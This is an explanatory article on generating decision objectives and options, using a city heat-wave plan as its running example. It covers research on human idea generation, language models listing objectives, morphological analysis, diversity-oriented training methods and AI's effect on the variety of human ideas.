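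Students in the internship group rated the objectives they had forgotten nearly as important as the ones they had listed, at 6.8 against 7.4 on a nine-point scale. A decoy that nobody had mentioned scored only 2.9, so the students were not just approving whatever they saw. In the second group, 35% had not listed the objective they later ranked first.

Experienced managers did no better. In the 1990s, Keeney interviewed twelve executives of a software company that the disc-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen firms. Their combined answers contained 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that these described the company's aims. The average executive had named 36% of them, and only one had named more than half. Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that such gaps led to worse decisions.

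### Reminders that work and reminders that don't

To find out why people forget objectives, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, sorted the earlier master lists into four categories of related objectives. The 62 students in the first group listed an average of 2.60 objectives from their best-covered category and 0.58 from their worst-covered one. If they had forgotten objectives at random, those averages would have been about 1.84 and 1.36. People concentrate on one kind of objective and neglect others, much as a language model that fixates keeps returning to the same categories.

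The team then tested remedies. In one experiment, 158 MBA students received one of three answer sheets:

- Students with a blank sheet listed 9.2 objectives and missed 7.9 that they later ticked.
- Students whose sheet had headings such as "personal costs" listed 12.7 but still missed 7.9. Their lists were more detailed without being more complete.
- Students who saw four sample objectives missed 10.8. Three of the samples were about reputation or ranking, and the researchers suggest that such examples may hold people's thinking close to them.

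Asking again worked better, as long as people believed they had missed something. In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for an internship and then received one of six follow-up requests. Five of these began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives on their first try, and that most can find more with a little effort.

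| Follow-up request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any, with four category names | 3.56 |

Students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9). Category names made no reliable difference once people had read the warning.

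These figures count lines on a page, so they probably overstate the gain. In a smaller test with twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, a second attempt with category names added 4.5 lines but only 2.9 relevant objectives that the first list had missed, which is still an increase of about 30%.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own list first and then try to double it. An official who has written down six aims for the heat plan would then look for another six. Giving a model the same challenge may be less informative, because it will usually supply nine more objectives if asked for nine, and somebody has to check whether they are new.

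### Using objectives to find options

People also overlook options. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, people identified less than half of their alternatives when the full range wasn't obvious, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they thought of. In the other four, using objectives as prompts increased both the number and the quality of alternatives. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* reports that such prompts improved the quality of alternatives regardless of how experienced people were.

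Siebert's *How to become your own decision architect and make better career decisions* divides the procedure into three steps. People first look for options that do very well on one objective, then for ones that do well on two, and finally for ones that do well on as many as possible. Siebert recalls comparing dozens of replacements after a car broke down, without considering public transport or an e-bike. The objective of protecting the environment would have brought those options to mind.

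In the lecture slides *Improving Your Decision-Making*, Keeney reports how many ideas students had for getting more out of an internship. They came up with 5.5 ideas before listing their objectives, 3.9 more by using the objectives, and another 5.7 by focusing on each objective separately. The slides don't compare these students with a group that tried again without using objectives, so extra time may explain some of the gain.

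People can produce more ideas, or better ones, without producing a broader range. Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003) measured breadth in *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition* by sorting solutions into categories. They asked 120 students to help a lawyer who had refused a romantic relationship with her supervisor and was now getting worse assignments. Some students saw two conflicting objectives one after the other and wrote solutions after each. Others saw both objectives together, or neither.

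Students who saw one objective at a time produced more solutions, from more categories, than either of the other groups, and more solutions that satisfied both objectives. Seeing both objectives together led to fewer solutions that served only one, but did not widen the range. The comparison is flawed because only the one-at-a-time group had two rounds of writing. A second attempt can help by itself, though the plain review in the internship experiment added very little.

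For a heat plan, two conflicting objectives might be to protect people who can't leave home and to avoid new spending. The first alone suggests grants for bedroom air conditioners, and the second suggests keeping libraries open at night. Together, they might suggest having volunteers take turns phoning people who live alone. An official using a model could give each objective its own new session, then ask for options that serve two objectives at once. This could produce broader results because each session would start from a different aim, much as persona prompts start sessions from different people's perspectives. However, the experiments above tested people, not models.

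### How well a model lists objectives

The official could also ask a model for the objectives themselves. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested this on six published decision analyses in which specialists had worked out the objectives in detail. The decisions concerned evacuating large buildings, assessing junior soldiers, energy for the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity, automated driving and early drug development.

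Each decision had two prompts. The simple one described the setting in one sentence and asked for objectives beginning with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed one also explained nine properties of a good set and asked for fundamental objectives only. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered all twelve prompts. The two researchers separately scored each list from 1 to 7, agreed on joint scores, and had at least one author of each original analysis review them.

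| Property | Meaning | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow it | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option affects it | 5 |
| Measurable | Clear measures exist | 5 |
| Operational | People can get the information they need | 5 |
| Essential | The set contains only what the decision needs | 3 |
| Non-redundant | The set counts nothing twice | 3 |
| Complete | The set leaves out nothing important | 2.75 |
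| Decomposable | People can judge each objective separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | The set groups similar objectives together | 2 |

The individual objectives were mostly sound, but the sets were poor. For building evacuation, the model listed twenty objectives without mentioning risks to rescuers or the effect on friends and relatives. For automated driving, it left out speed and comfort but included means objectives such as a short response time. Its most complete lists, which scored 6 and 5.5, were for military energy. The specialists had taken their military energy objectives from public documents, which the model had probably seen in training. The model may therefore give its most complete lists where somebody has already published one and the official needs its help least.

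Detailed instructions hardly helped. They raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. The model mostly did not follow the instruction to leave out means objectives.

For cybersecurity and drug development, Simon and Siebert tried two further techniques. In one, they guided the model step by step using Keeney's suggestions for finding objectives, such as writing a wish list. In the other, they criticised the model's first list without giving away the answer and asked for a revision. They compared the results using Cliff's delta, which pairs every score in one set with every score in another, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the first score is lower from the share in which it is higher. Compared with the detailed prompt, the delta was 0.167 for step-by-step guidance alone, 0.231 for criticism alone and 0.386 for both together. The delta for the detailed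 prompt compared with the simple one was only 0.060.

Most of that improvement came from shorter, less redundant lists. With both techniques, each list shrank to six objectives, and the scores for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity but fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug development.

When people use a list of objectives to think of new options, a missing objective does more harm than a duplicated one. A missing objective can leave a whole group of options undiscovered. For instance, an official whose list omits the safety of care workers may never think of measures that shorten their rounds in the heat. A duplicate only wastes a little time at this stage, although it would distort a later comparison of the options by counting the same advantage twice. Keeney's slides even recommend using means objectives to generate options, as long as people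 don't use them to compare the results.

The low scores don't show that a model is worse than the official, because the benchmark was the published work of specialists and the researchers didn't score any lists by ordinary people. The raters also knew that a model had written the lists. Keeney, who wrote the evacuation study, told the researchers that both of the model's lists were "better than most individuals could create", though not good enough for a proper analysis. The researchers ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and report broadly similar results, except that Gemini's lists were shorter. These models are all old now, and current ones may leave out less.

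Simon and Siebert recommend dividing the work into four steps:

1. People and the model each draw up a list, with people going first so that the model's answers don't influence them.
2. People merge the lists, keeping whatever is essential and not redundant.
3. The model improves the wording of individual objectives, and people then group similar ones and remove overlaps.
4. People check that the final set fits the actual decision, and go back to an earlier step if it doesn't.

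The researchers demonstrate this on military energy, using an invented human list of nine objectives and a model's list of twelve. Six objectives appeared in both lists. In the merger, the researchers also kept three that appeared in only one list, but discarded two from the human list, to create domestic jobs and to reduce political friction. After the third step, six objectives remained. The set can broaden mainly during the merger, because the later steps mostly shorten it. Someone looking for options should keep the discarded objectives on a separate page, because an aim too minor to decide between options can still suggest a good option.

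### A morphological box for heat deaths

The second method divides up the options instead of the aims. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and called it morphological analysis, after the study of form. From the 1990s, Tom Ritchey adapted it for policy problems in Swedish defence research, using software to keep track of the combinations. It has four steps:

1. Choose the dimensions on which options can differ.
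2. List the possible values of each dimension. The resulting table is a morphological box.
3. Compare the values two at a time and strike out the pairs that can't occur together.
4. Read off the combinations that contain no struck pair, and think of an option for each one that looks useful.

The grid that Deng and colleagues used to count product ideas was a box of this kind, but they used it to sort ideas that already existed. Here it produces them. A box for heat deaths could have four dimensions with four values each:

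| What the measure supplies | Who acts | Where the person at risk is | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | City government | Public place | Years ahead |
| Information | Employers | Workplace | As the heat approaches |
| Personal contact | Landlords | Care home | By day during the heat |
| Money | Neighbours | Private home | By night during the heat |

Taking one value from each column gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. Checking them all would be tedious, but the third step needs far fewer checks. Four columns make six pairs of columns, and each pair of columns has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 96 checks. In general, a box with d dimensions of v values each has vᵈ combinations but only

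d(d − 1)/2 × v²

pairs. With six dimensions of five values, that means 15,625 combinations and 375 checks.

Only one pair in the heat-wave box clearly has to be removed. If "personal contact" means checking on somebody in danger, it can't happen years ahead. Removing that pair eliminates 16 combinations and leaves 240.

The invented list of ten measures from the first section fills five of them, if alerts, leaflets and radio messages count as reaching people at home:

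- The library cooling centres, pools, parked buses and misting stations are all cooling by the city in public places by day.
- The street trees and pale paving are cooling by the city in public places, years ahead.
- The reflective roofs are cooling by the city in private homes, years ahead.
- The text alerts and leaflets are information from the city to private homes as the heat approaches.
- The radio campaign is information from the city to private homes by day during the heat.

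Five out of 240 combinations overstates how narrow the list is, because ten measures could fill ten combinations at most. Counting pairs gives a better measure. Ten measures could include up to 60 of the 95 remaining pairs, and these ten include 19. No measure involves money, personal contact, a workplace or a care home, none operates at night, and the city government carries out all of them. This list is an illustration, and a real model's list could cover more or less.

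Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough to include each of the original 96 pairs exactly once, so nobody has to think of all 240 options to use the box. The next table shows one such selection, with a possible measure for each combination.

| Who acts | Public place | Workplace | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City government | Permanent signs to cool places (information, years ahead) | Portable coolers on loan to workshops (cooling, as the heat approaches) | Visits by city nurses (contact, by day) | Free electricity for air conditioning (money, by night) |
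| Employers | Air-conditioned lobbies open to passers-by (cooling, by day) | Heat-stroke warnings for night shifts (information, by night) | Donations for air conditioning (money, years ahead) | Calls to staff who live alone (contact, as the heat approaches) |
| Landlords | Caretakers who check on people sleeping outside (contact, by night) | Lower rent for shops that close in the hot afternoon (money, by day) | Advice on which rooms overheat (information, as the heat approaches) | External shutters (cooling, years ahead) |
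| Neighbours | A collection for taxis to cool places (money, as the heat approaches) | Impossible (contact, years ahead) | Ice and spare fans (cooling, by night) | Reminders to close the blinds (information, by day) |

Some of these options are weak. For example, a taxi collection is unlikely to save many lives. But free electricity at night could help people who own an air conditioner and are afraid of the bill, which is a different problem from not owning one.

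The selection also misses five usable pairs because they are part of the impossible combination. One of them is neighbours with personal contact, so the table leaves out night-time visits from neighbours, one of the most obvious measures in the box. The official should add these five pairs separately. Even a selection with every pair leaves out most combinations of three or four values, so it is only a starting point for exploring the box.

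A model is good at writing a measure for a named combination. A request for "something landlords could do at night for people in public places" makes the usual answer hard to give, but a model might still propose that landlords open a cooling centre in the lobby. Somebody should sort the finished measures again without seeing which combination each was written for. If several end up under the same combination, the box has mostly relabelled the same idea.

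### How a model can narrow the box

Mistakes in the early steps lose the most combinations. Wrongly striking out one pair removes at most 16 combinations from the heat-wave box, while leaving out one value, such as health workers as a fifth actor, loses 60 usable ones. Leaving out a dimension can lose far more, because a fifth column with four values would raise the total from 240 to as many as 960. If time is short, the official should work on the column headings before checking any pairs.

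A model asked to choose the headings may suggest the usual ones in policy reports, such as cost, timescale and type of measure, and leave out who acts. The official can get better headings from the objectives, by asking what would have to change about a measure for it to serve each one. For example, helping people who can't leave home requires a column for where people are, and protecting them while they sleep requires one for the time of day.

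The official can find missing values by taking a few real measures from elsewhere and looking for a place for each in the box. The broader list in the first section included a rule that employers stop outdoor work in the afternoon. That measure has no place in this box, because limiting each column to four values excluded rules and health workers. Columns in a real box can have different lengths, so there is no reason to drop a useful value to make the table neat.

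Striking out pairs is risky because an unusual pair can look impossible. Ritchey distinguishes pairs that contradict each other by definition, pairs that can't occur in practice and pairs that people reject on ethical or political grounds. Only the first kind is safe to strike out immediately. Suppose a model also strikes out money by night, employers with private homes, and neighbours with workplaces because they sound unfamiliar. The box shrinks from 240 combinations to 196, losing the free electricity and the employers' calls to staff who live alone. Neighbours with workplaces is also possible, because residents could offer a shaded yard to people working on a building site next door.

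It helps to make the model try to write one measure for a pair before rejecting that pair, and to make it state the kind of objection. A person then needs to read only the rejected pairs, which should be a small part of the 96.

The argument for using a model this way rests more on the structure of the box than on experiments. *A LLM-augmented Morphological Analysis Approach for Conceptual Design* (2024) had a language model help designers divide up a problem, generate partial solutions and combine them, with feedback to adapt the results. The paper reports better designs and less mental effort for the designers, but neither result shows that they considered a wider range of options. There is stronger evidence that the draft-and-revise prompt adds breadth, from counts across hundreds of sessions, and it takes much less work. A box is worth the extra effort mainly when the decision is important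 and somebody will have to explain which possibilities the team considered.

### From single measures to whole plans

A city will choose a plan that combines several measures from the box, and a strategy table helps people put such plans together. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, popularised this tool. Each column is a decision that has to be made in any case, with the available choices listed below it. A plan consists of one choice from every column and a theme, which is the reason the choices belong together.

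In the following example, each row is one plan:

| Theme | Cooling at home | Contact at night | Outdoor work | Public buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect people who can't leave home | Grants for air conditioners | Nurses call everyone on a register | Current rules | Current hours |
| Spend as little as possible this summer | Fans on loan | Neighbours call each other | No work from 1 to 5 p.m. | Libraries open until midnight |
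| Make the city cooler within ten years | Shutters required in rented flats | Current services | Shade required on building sites | Reflective roofs |

With three choices in each column, 81 plans are possible, and the table shows only three. A morphological box removes the combinations that can't work and leaves the rest for inspection, while a strategy table picks out a few plans that make sense as a whole. The strategy table is faster to use and easier to discuss, but it offers less protection against familiar thinking because the plans depend on the themes. If a model chooses the themes, it may offer three versions of a long-term, technology-based plan.

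The official can reduce that risk by basing each theme on a different fundamental objective and including at least one theme that nobody on the team likes. A plan for a single summer with no new technology may lose the final vote, but some of its parts, such as the midnight libraries, could still improve the plan that wins.

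## Changing the model, or asking several

Better prompts and a morphological box don't change the model itself. Developers can change how they train it, and anyone who can download a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, can edit them. The heat-wave official probably can't do either, but can give several models the same request.

### Rewarding good answers that are rare

Ordinary preference training often compares the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, whether or not the winner is already the model's favourite. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how training chooses the pair. Their method, DivPO, has three steps:

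1. The model writes a pool of answers to one request, and a reward model scores them.
2. The researchers set aside the answers close to the top score and those close to the bottom score.
3. Training favours the rarest of the good answers over the most common of the poor ones.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent people, each with a first name, birthplace and job. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Training with DivPO made these details up to 30% more varied than the original model's and up to 45.6% more varied than after ordinary preference training. Quality, as scored by a reward model, stayed about the same. In a second test, on keywords for stories, variety rose by 74.6%, but neither task is much like proposing measures for a city.

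*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a reinforcement learning method that rewards rarity as well as quality. The model writes eight answers to a request, and a classifier trained on human judgements identifies which mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other seven that differ from it.

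This reverses the earlier example, in which a reward of 0.8 for cooling centres and 0.7 for evening calls could make evening calls disappear. If seven of the eight answers propose cooling centres, each of those differs from only one other answer, so its reward falls to 0.8 × 1/7, or 0.11. The single answer about evening calls keeps its 0.7. As evening calls become more common, their advantage shrinks. If these are the only two proposals and the groups of answers are large, the two rewards are equal when cooling centres make up about 53% of the answers.

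The table shows the average number of different answers to one request, and how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers over a reference model's on a general test of helpfulness.

| Training | Different answers, 8B model | Preferred, 8B model | Different answers, 70B model | Preferred, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
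| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Darling mostly preserved the smaller model's variety while improving its answers, and it made the larger model more varied too. The gain in variety may be somewhat inflated, because the training and test classifiers were trained on the same human judgements. The requests were more like quick questions than requests for a list. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the original 70B model always gave Amazon, while the retrained one gave three other shops.

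Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes a similar method, CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

### Training on many valid answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains base models on texts that each describe a task and then give many answers to it in random order, such as different people's replies to a survey. The model learns to predict only the answers. Any of them could come first, so the model does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description.

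The researchers tested this on 22 tasks, each with many correct answers that a program can check. They took 100 answers to each task and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives averages for three model families.

| Version | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary assistant | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |

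Ordinary assistants mostly gave valid answers but repeated them. The count includes any answer with different text as a separate answer, which would overstate the number of distinct heat-wave measures.

People also judged whether Gemma's answers to 200 open-ended requests were usable. On one set of 100, the model trained with Spectrum Tuning gave a larger number of distinct usable answers than either the base model or the assistant. On the other set, it did about as well as the base model and often failed to follow limits such as "in five words". The tuned models also did worse than ordinary assistants on general tests of ability. One of them might therefore supply short titles for the official's list, with an ordinary assistant working out the details. The tuned models are public, so a technical team could try this without training a model.

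### Matching the variety of human answers

DivPO, Darling and Spectrum Tuning all try to make answers more varied, but a model can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, measures this with the collision ratio

R = C(model) / C(people),

where C is the chance that two answers match, which was 0.38 for the shares of 50, 30 and 20% in the earlier example. If people have those shares, a model that gives each proposal a third of the time has an R of 0.88 and is too varied. One that has narrowed to 78, 17 and 5% has an R of 1.7 and is too uniform.

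The researchers trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to 473 questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the possible answers. It took about 3,000 training examples to bring all four models' typical ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Three models started out too uniform. Qwen3.5-2B started with ratios between 0.99 and 1.10, but they got worse before they improved, reaching 2.22 on one survey. Training on a small set of examples can therefore narrow the answers of a model that already matched people well.

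On 2,647 programming problems, typical ratios before training ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were too varied and both Gemma models were too uniform, and training moved all four closer to 1. The comparison covered the structure of programs that Python could parse, whether or not they solved the problem.

A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right, because a model that reversed the shares to 20, 30 and 50% would also score 1. The researchers therefore checked what percentage of the model's survey answers would have to change to match people's. That percentage typically fell from 32–76% to 6–11%.

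The models learned how often to choose each answer the surveys supplied, but they didn't learn to generate new ones. Using the method on heat plans would require thousands of proposals from people, and a model that matched those proposals perfectly would also repeat the kind of omissions that students made in the campus parking experiment.

### Editing a finished model

Someone with access to the weights can also change a model without retraining it. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this using two sets of short prompts, one creative ("Surprise me") and one not ("Be precise"). It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the signals reaching it while the model reads the prompts. It then takes the weights that score high on the creative prompts but not on the others and increases them by a fixed percentage.

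Activation steering changes the signals inside the network while the model writes, without changing its weights. Researchers averaged these signals over highly varied answers and over less varied ones, then added the difference to the model's signals.

They tried both methods on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to write a one-sentence creative use for an object such as a brick, and a one-paragraph design for a game-show challenge. The table shows how much the average embedding similarity fell.

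| Answers compared | CreativityNeuro | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object, same model | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Uses for an object, different models | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Game-show challenges, same model | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Game-show challenges, different models | 6.3% | 2.5% |

These changes are small. A 5.5% cut would lower a similarity of 0.80 only to about 0.76. In the metaphor experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, just asking the model to answer as a startling poet cut average similarity by about 15%. CreativityNeuro had a larger effect on single words. When the models were asked to name unrelated words, each model's ten most common answers fell from 25.5% of its total to about 15% after editing.

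The team also had 720 people rate the sentences and paragraphs. CreativityNeuro made the answers more original and surprising, but the uses it gave for objects were less useful. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell by about 3 percentage points, and trying to protect the weights involved in factual answers made it fall slightly further. A heat plan needs useful ideas and correct facts, so better prompts are the safer choice.

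### What a second model can add

A second model helps if it suggests options that the first omits. Suppose model A proposes evening calls in 1% of sessions and model B in 20%. The table shows the chance that the official sees evening calls at least once in ten sessions.

| Ten sessions | Chance of seeing evening calls |
|---|---|
| All with model A | 10% |
| Five with each model | 69% |
| All with model B | 89% |

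If both models propose evening calls in only 1% of sessions, splitting the sessions between them adds nothing. If the models differ, a mixture protects against having picked the wrong one, though it won't beat using only the model most likely to propose that option. The official doesn't know in advance which model that is, and the best model for one option may be the worst for another.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test at equal cost in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. They asked for products that college students could buy for under $50 and collected 2,000 ideas from each model in 20 batches. They then compared random samples of 100 ideas, including a mixed sample with 25 ideas from each of four models. They scored each sample's diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity of its ideas.

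| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, before chatbots were common | 0.773 |
| Mixture of the four models below | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |

The mixture came close to the students, and Terwiesch and colleagues recommend pooling. However, the mixture beat GPT-4 Turbo by only 0.007, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. It beat the average of its four models by more, about 0.03. Judging from the scores, two ideas from different models were about 0.77 apart on average, compared with 0.74 for two from the same model.

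The choice of model mattered more than mixing. One model outside the mixture, o3-mini, scored only 0.495 because so many of its ideas were desk organisers. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the mixed ideas, and all these models are now old. Listing product ideas is fairly similar to listing options for a decision, but a bad product idea is easier to discard than a bad policy.

### Sixteen readings of one case

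A larger panel of models gave a similarly modest result on a task closer to professional advice. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen fictional psychotherapy cases to sixteen models from ten families. Each model explained every case thirty times, writing 600 to 800 words each time and using one or more of ten therapeutic approaches.

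The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which applies the effective-number formula to the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between texts. The eigenvalues show how the texts' variation is divided among independent directions. Identical texts score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated texts score 16. The panel averaged 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated answers from one model.

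The score isn't a count of views, although the paper's title suggests that sixteen models offered fewer than two. Sixteen texts with sixteen different ideas would score only about 3.9 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7, which is typical of different answers to one request. The rigid format probably also made the texts more alike. The comparison with one model is more informative and shows a gain of 18%, but the researchers added it after the experiment and based it on a single model. They didn't measure quality, because several readings of a case can be reasonable.

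They also found that the model whose answers differed most from the rest changed depending on which other models were on the panel. The official therefore can't always rely on the same model for unusual options.

### Keeping the models apart

Letting the models discuss the problem can remove the variety that a panel adds. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of AI agents write over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. Increasing a group from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups of agents playing junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were rated higher (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88), but the juniors' were the most workable. The group types ranked in the same order when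 the agents ran on different models.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) had five models from five companies build on one another's scientific ideas in turn. The group did worse than the strongest single model. The weaker models may partly explain this, so the result doesn't show that discussion was the only problem.

An official with time for ten sessions could give five different personas to each of two models, without showing either model the other's answers. Personas had a much larger effect than mixing models, though the studies used different measures. Dividing the personas between two models takes little extra work. Each session should produce a full list, because variety fell sharply when Terwiesch and colleagues asked for only one idea per session. If the second model adds no new combinations after sorting, a third model is probably not worth the time.

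### A base model or a specialist

A base model may add more to a panel than another assistant would, because it hasn't gone through the training that narrows answers. Figures from Sorensen and colleagues show that a base model needs a few examples as well as a description.

The official would write the start of a document for the model to continue, such as "Measures that cities have used to reduce deaths during heat waves", followed by three titles. The titles should differ in kind, for example a rule for employers, a grant for tenants and a visit by a nurse, because the examples influence what the model writes next. Many of the answers will be useless, so asking for titles is better than asking for full plans. Developers often keep the base versions of their leading models private, but several open model families include one.

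The case for a specialised model is weaker because it rests mainly on ClimateGPT's results in the climate study, and nobody seems to have tested whether adding a specialist widens a panel's list. A medical model might suggest more measures for people whose illness or medicines make heat dangerous, but it could just as easily focus on what doctors can do and leave out measures involving landlords.

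## Deciding who lists options first

Reading a list of options, whether from one model or several, can change what people would have proposed themselves. The official could show colleagues the model's heat-wave measures and ask for additions, or collect the colleagues' own measures first. Experiments on stories, product ideas and uses for everyday objects give some guidance, although none of those described here involved officials drawing up a real plan.

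### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had help.

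| Change compared with writers working alone | One idea available | Up to five available |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Usefulness here meant that a story suited its readers and could become a publishable book. The similarity score compares embeddings on a scale of 0 to 100, and scores for stories by people working alone covered a range of only 8.1 points. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of that range, so more ideas led to better ratings without making the stories noticeably more alike.

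Before writing, participants had to name ten words as different from each other as possible. For those who did badly on this test, having five ideas available raised the novelty of their writing by 10.7% and its usefulness by 11.5%, but made almost no difference for those who did well.

The writers' stories also moved towards the ideas GPT-4 had given them, so varying those ideas might prevent the loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested this by extending the experiment with 300 plots that a model had written as ten different personas. Stories based on these plots were as varied as stories by people working alone.

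### What people would have seen instead

Of three other experiments on whether a model's ideas reduce variety, one found a loss, one found a gain, and one found no clear difference. The results may differ partly because the experiments compared the model's ideas with different things.

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) analysed the ideas of 33 people who used ChatGPT for some tasks and a deck of cards called Oblique Strategies for others. The cards carry cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". One task was to make a jigsaw puzzle more engaging, and another was to imagine what would happen if gravity became very weak.

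Ideas from different people were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, at an average distance from the typical idea of 0.24 compared with 0.28. But each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, and with ChatGPT they fell into 27% more categories. The study was small, and it found no difference in how many ideas were unique to one person. Still, it suggests why users may not notice the loss of variety, since they can check their own list for repetition but can't see other people's lists.

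*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports that seeing many ChatGPT ideas mixed with human ones made people's own ideas more varied (Cliff's delta of 0.26 to 0.31) but no more original. The 844 volunteers saw examples of creative uses for an object, such as a tyre, then suggested one new use. Each person could do this for up to five objects, with a different kind of example set each time. One set contained only ideas from earlier participants, and the others mixed those with ideas from ChatGPT.

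When the examples came only from other people, answers became more alike as the experiment went on. Ashkinaze's team suggests that ChatGPT's ideas interrupted this convergence.

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 460 participants seven GPT-4o ideas for using an object. While they had this help, these participants' own ideas varied about as much from person to person as those of participants without it. This may be because each person's seven ideas were drawn at random from a pool of twenty, so people saw different lists. Another possible reason is that many participants seem to have preferred their own ideas, even though GPT-4o's scored almost half a point higher for originality on a five-point scale.

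| Task | What people saw from the model | What people saw in the comparison | Variety across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | GPT-4's story ideas | Nothing | Slightly lower |
| Toys and impossible events | ChatGPT's replies | Cryptic cards | Lower |
| One use for an object | Many ChatGPT ideas among people's ideas | Only people's ideas | Higher |
| Several uses for an object | Seven GPT-4o ideas | Nothing | No clear difference |

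For the official, the effect of a model's list probably depends on what it replaces. In a meeting where everyone hears the first speaker's proposal, a few of the model's measures could prompt the group to discuss options it would otherwise have missed. If the nurse and the housing officer would otherwise have written separate lists, showing both the same ten measures is more likely to narrow the combined set.

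*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a small overall loss of variety across 19 studies. The conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the loss at about a third of a standard deviation. The loss was larger on tasks that limited the range of suitable ideas than on very open ones. A heat plan has to fit a city's powers and budget, so it may be closer to the more limited tasks. According to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), however, existing experiments cover only a few combinations of tasks, tools and users.

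### Own ideas first, or the model's?

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, directly tested the effect of order with 60 online participants, who listed arguments for a health claim, such as that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

| Average result | Model from the start | Own ideas first |
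|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 |
| Similarity to the model's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Feeling of ownership, out of 7 | 3.97 | 4.99 |

The difference in the number of ideas could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The lower similarity is clearer but partly follows from the design, because nobody can copy an idea before seeing it. Each person's list was about equally varied in both groups, and Qin and colleagues did not measure variety across people. Their experiment therefore shows that starting alone preserves people's own ideas, but not that it produces a broader pool.

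In the study by Anderson and colleagues, about two thirds of the participants chose to write ideas before using ChatGPT. They ended up with no more ideas than the other participants, and their ideas were no more varied. This is weaker evidence about order, because people who choose to start alone may differ from those who don't.

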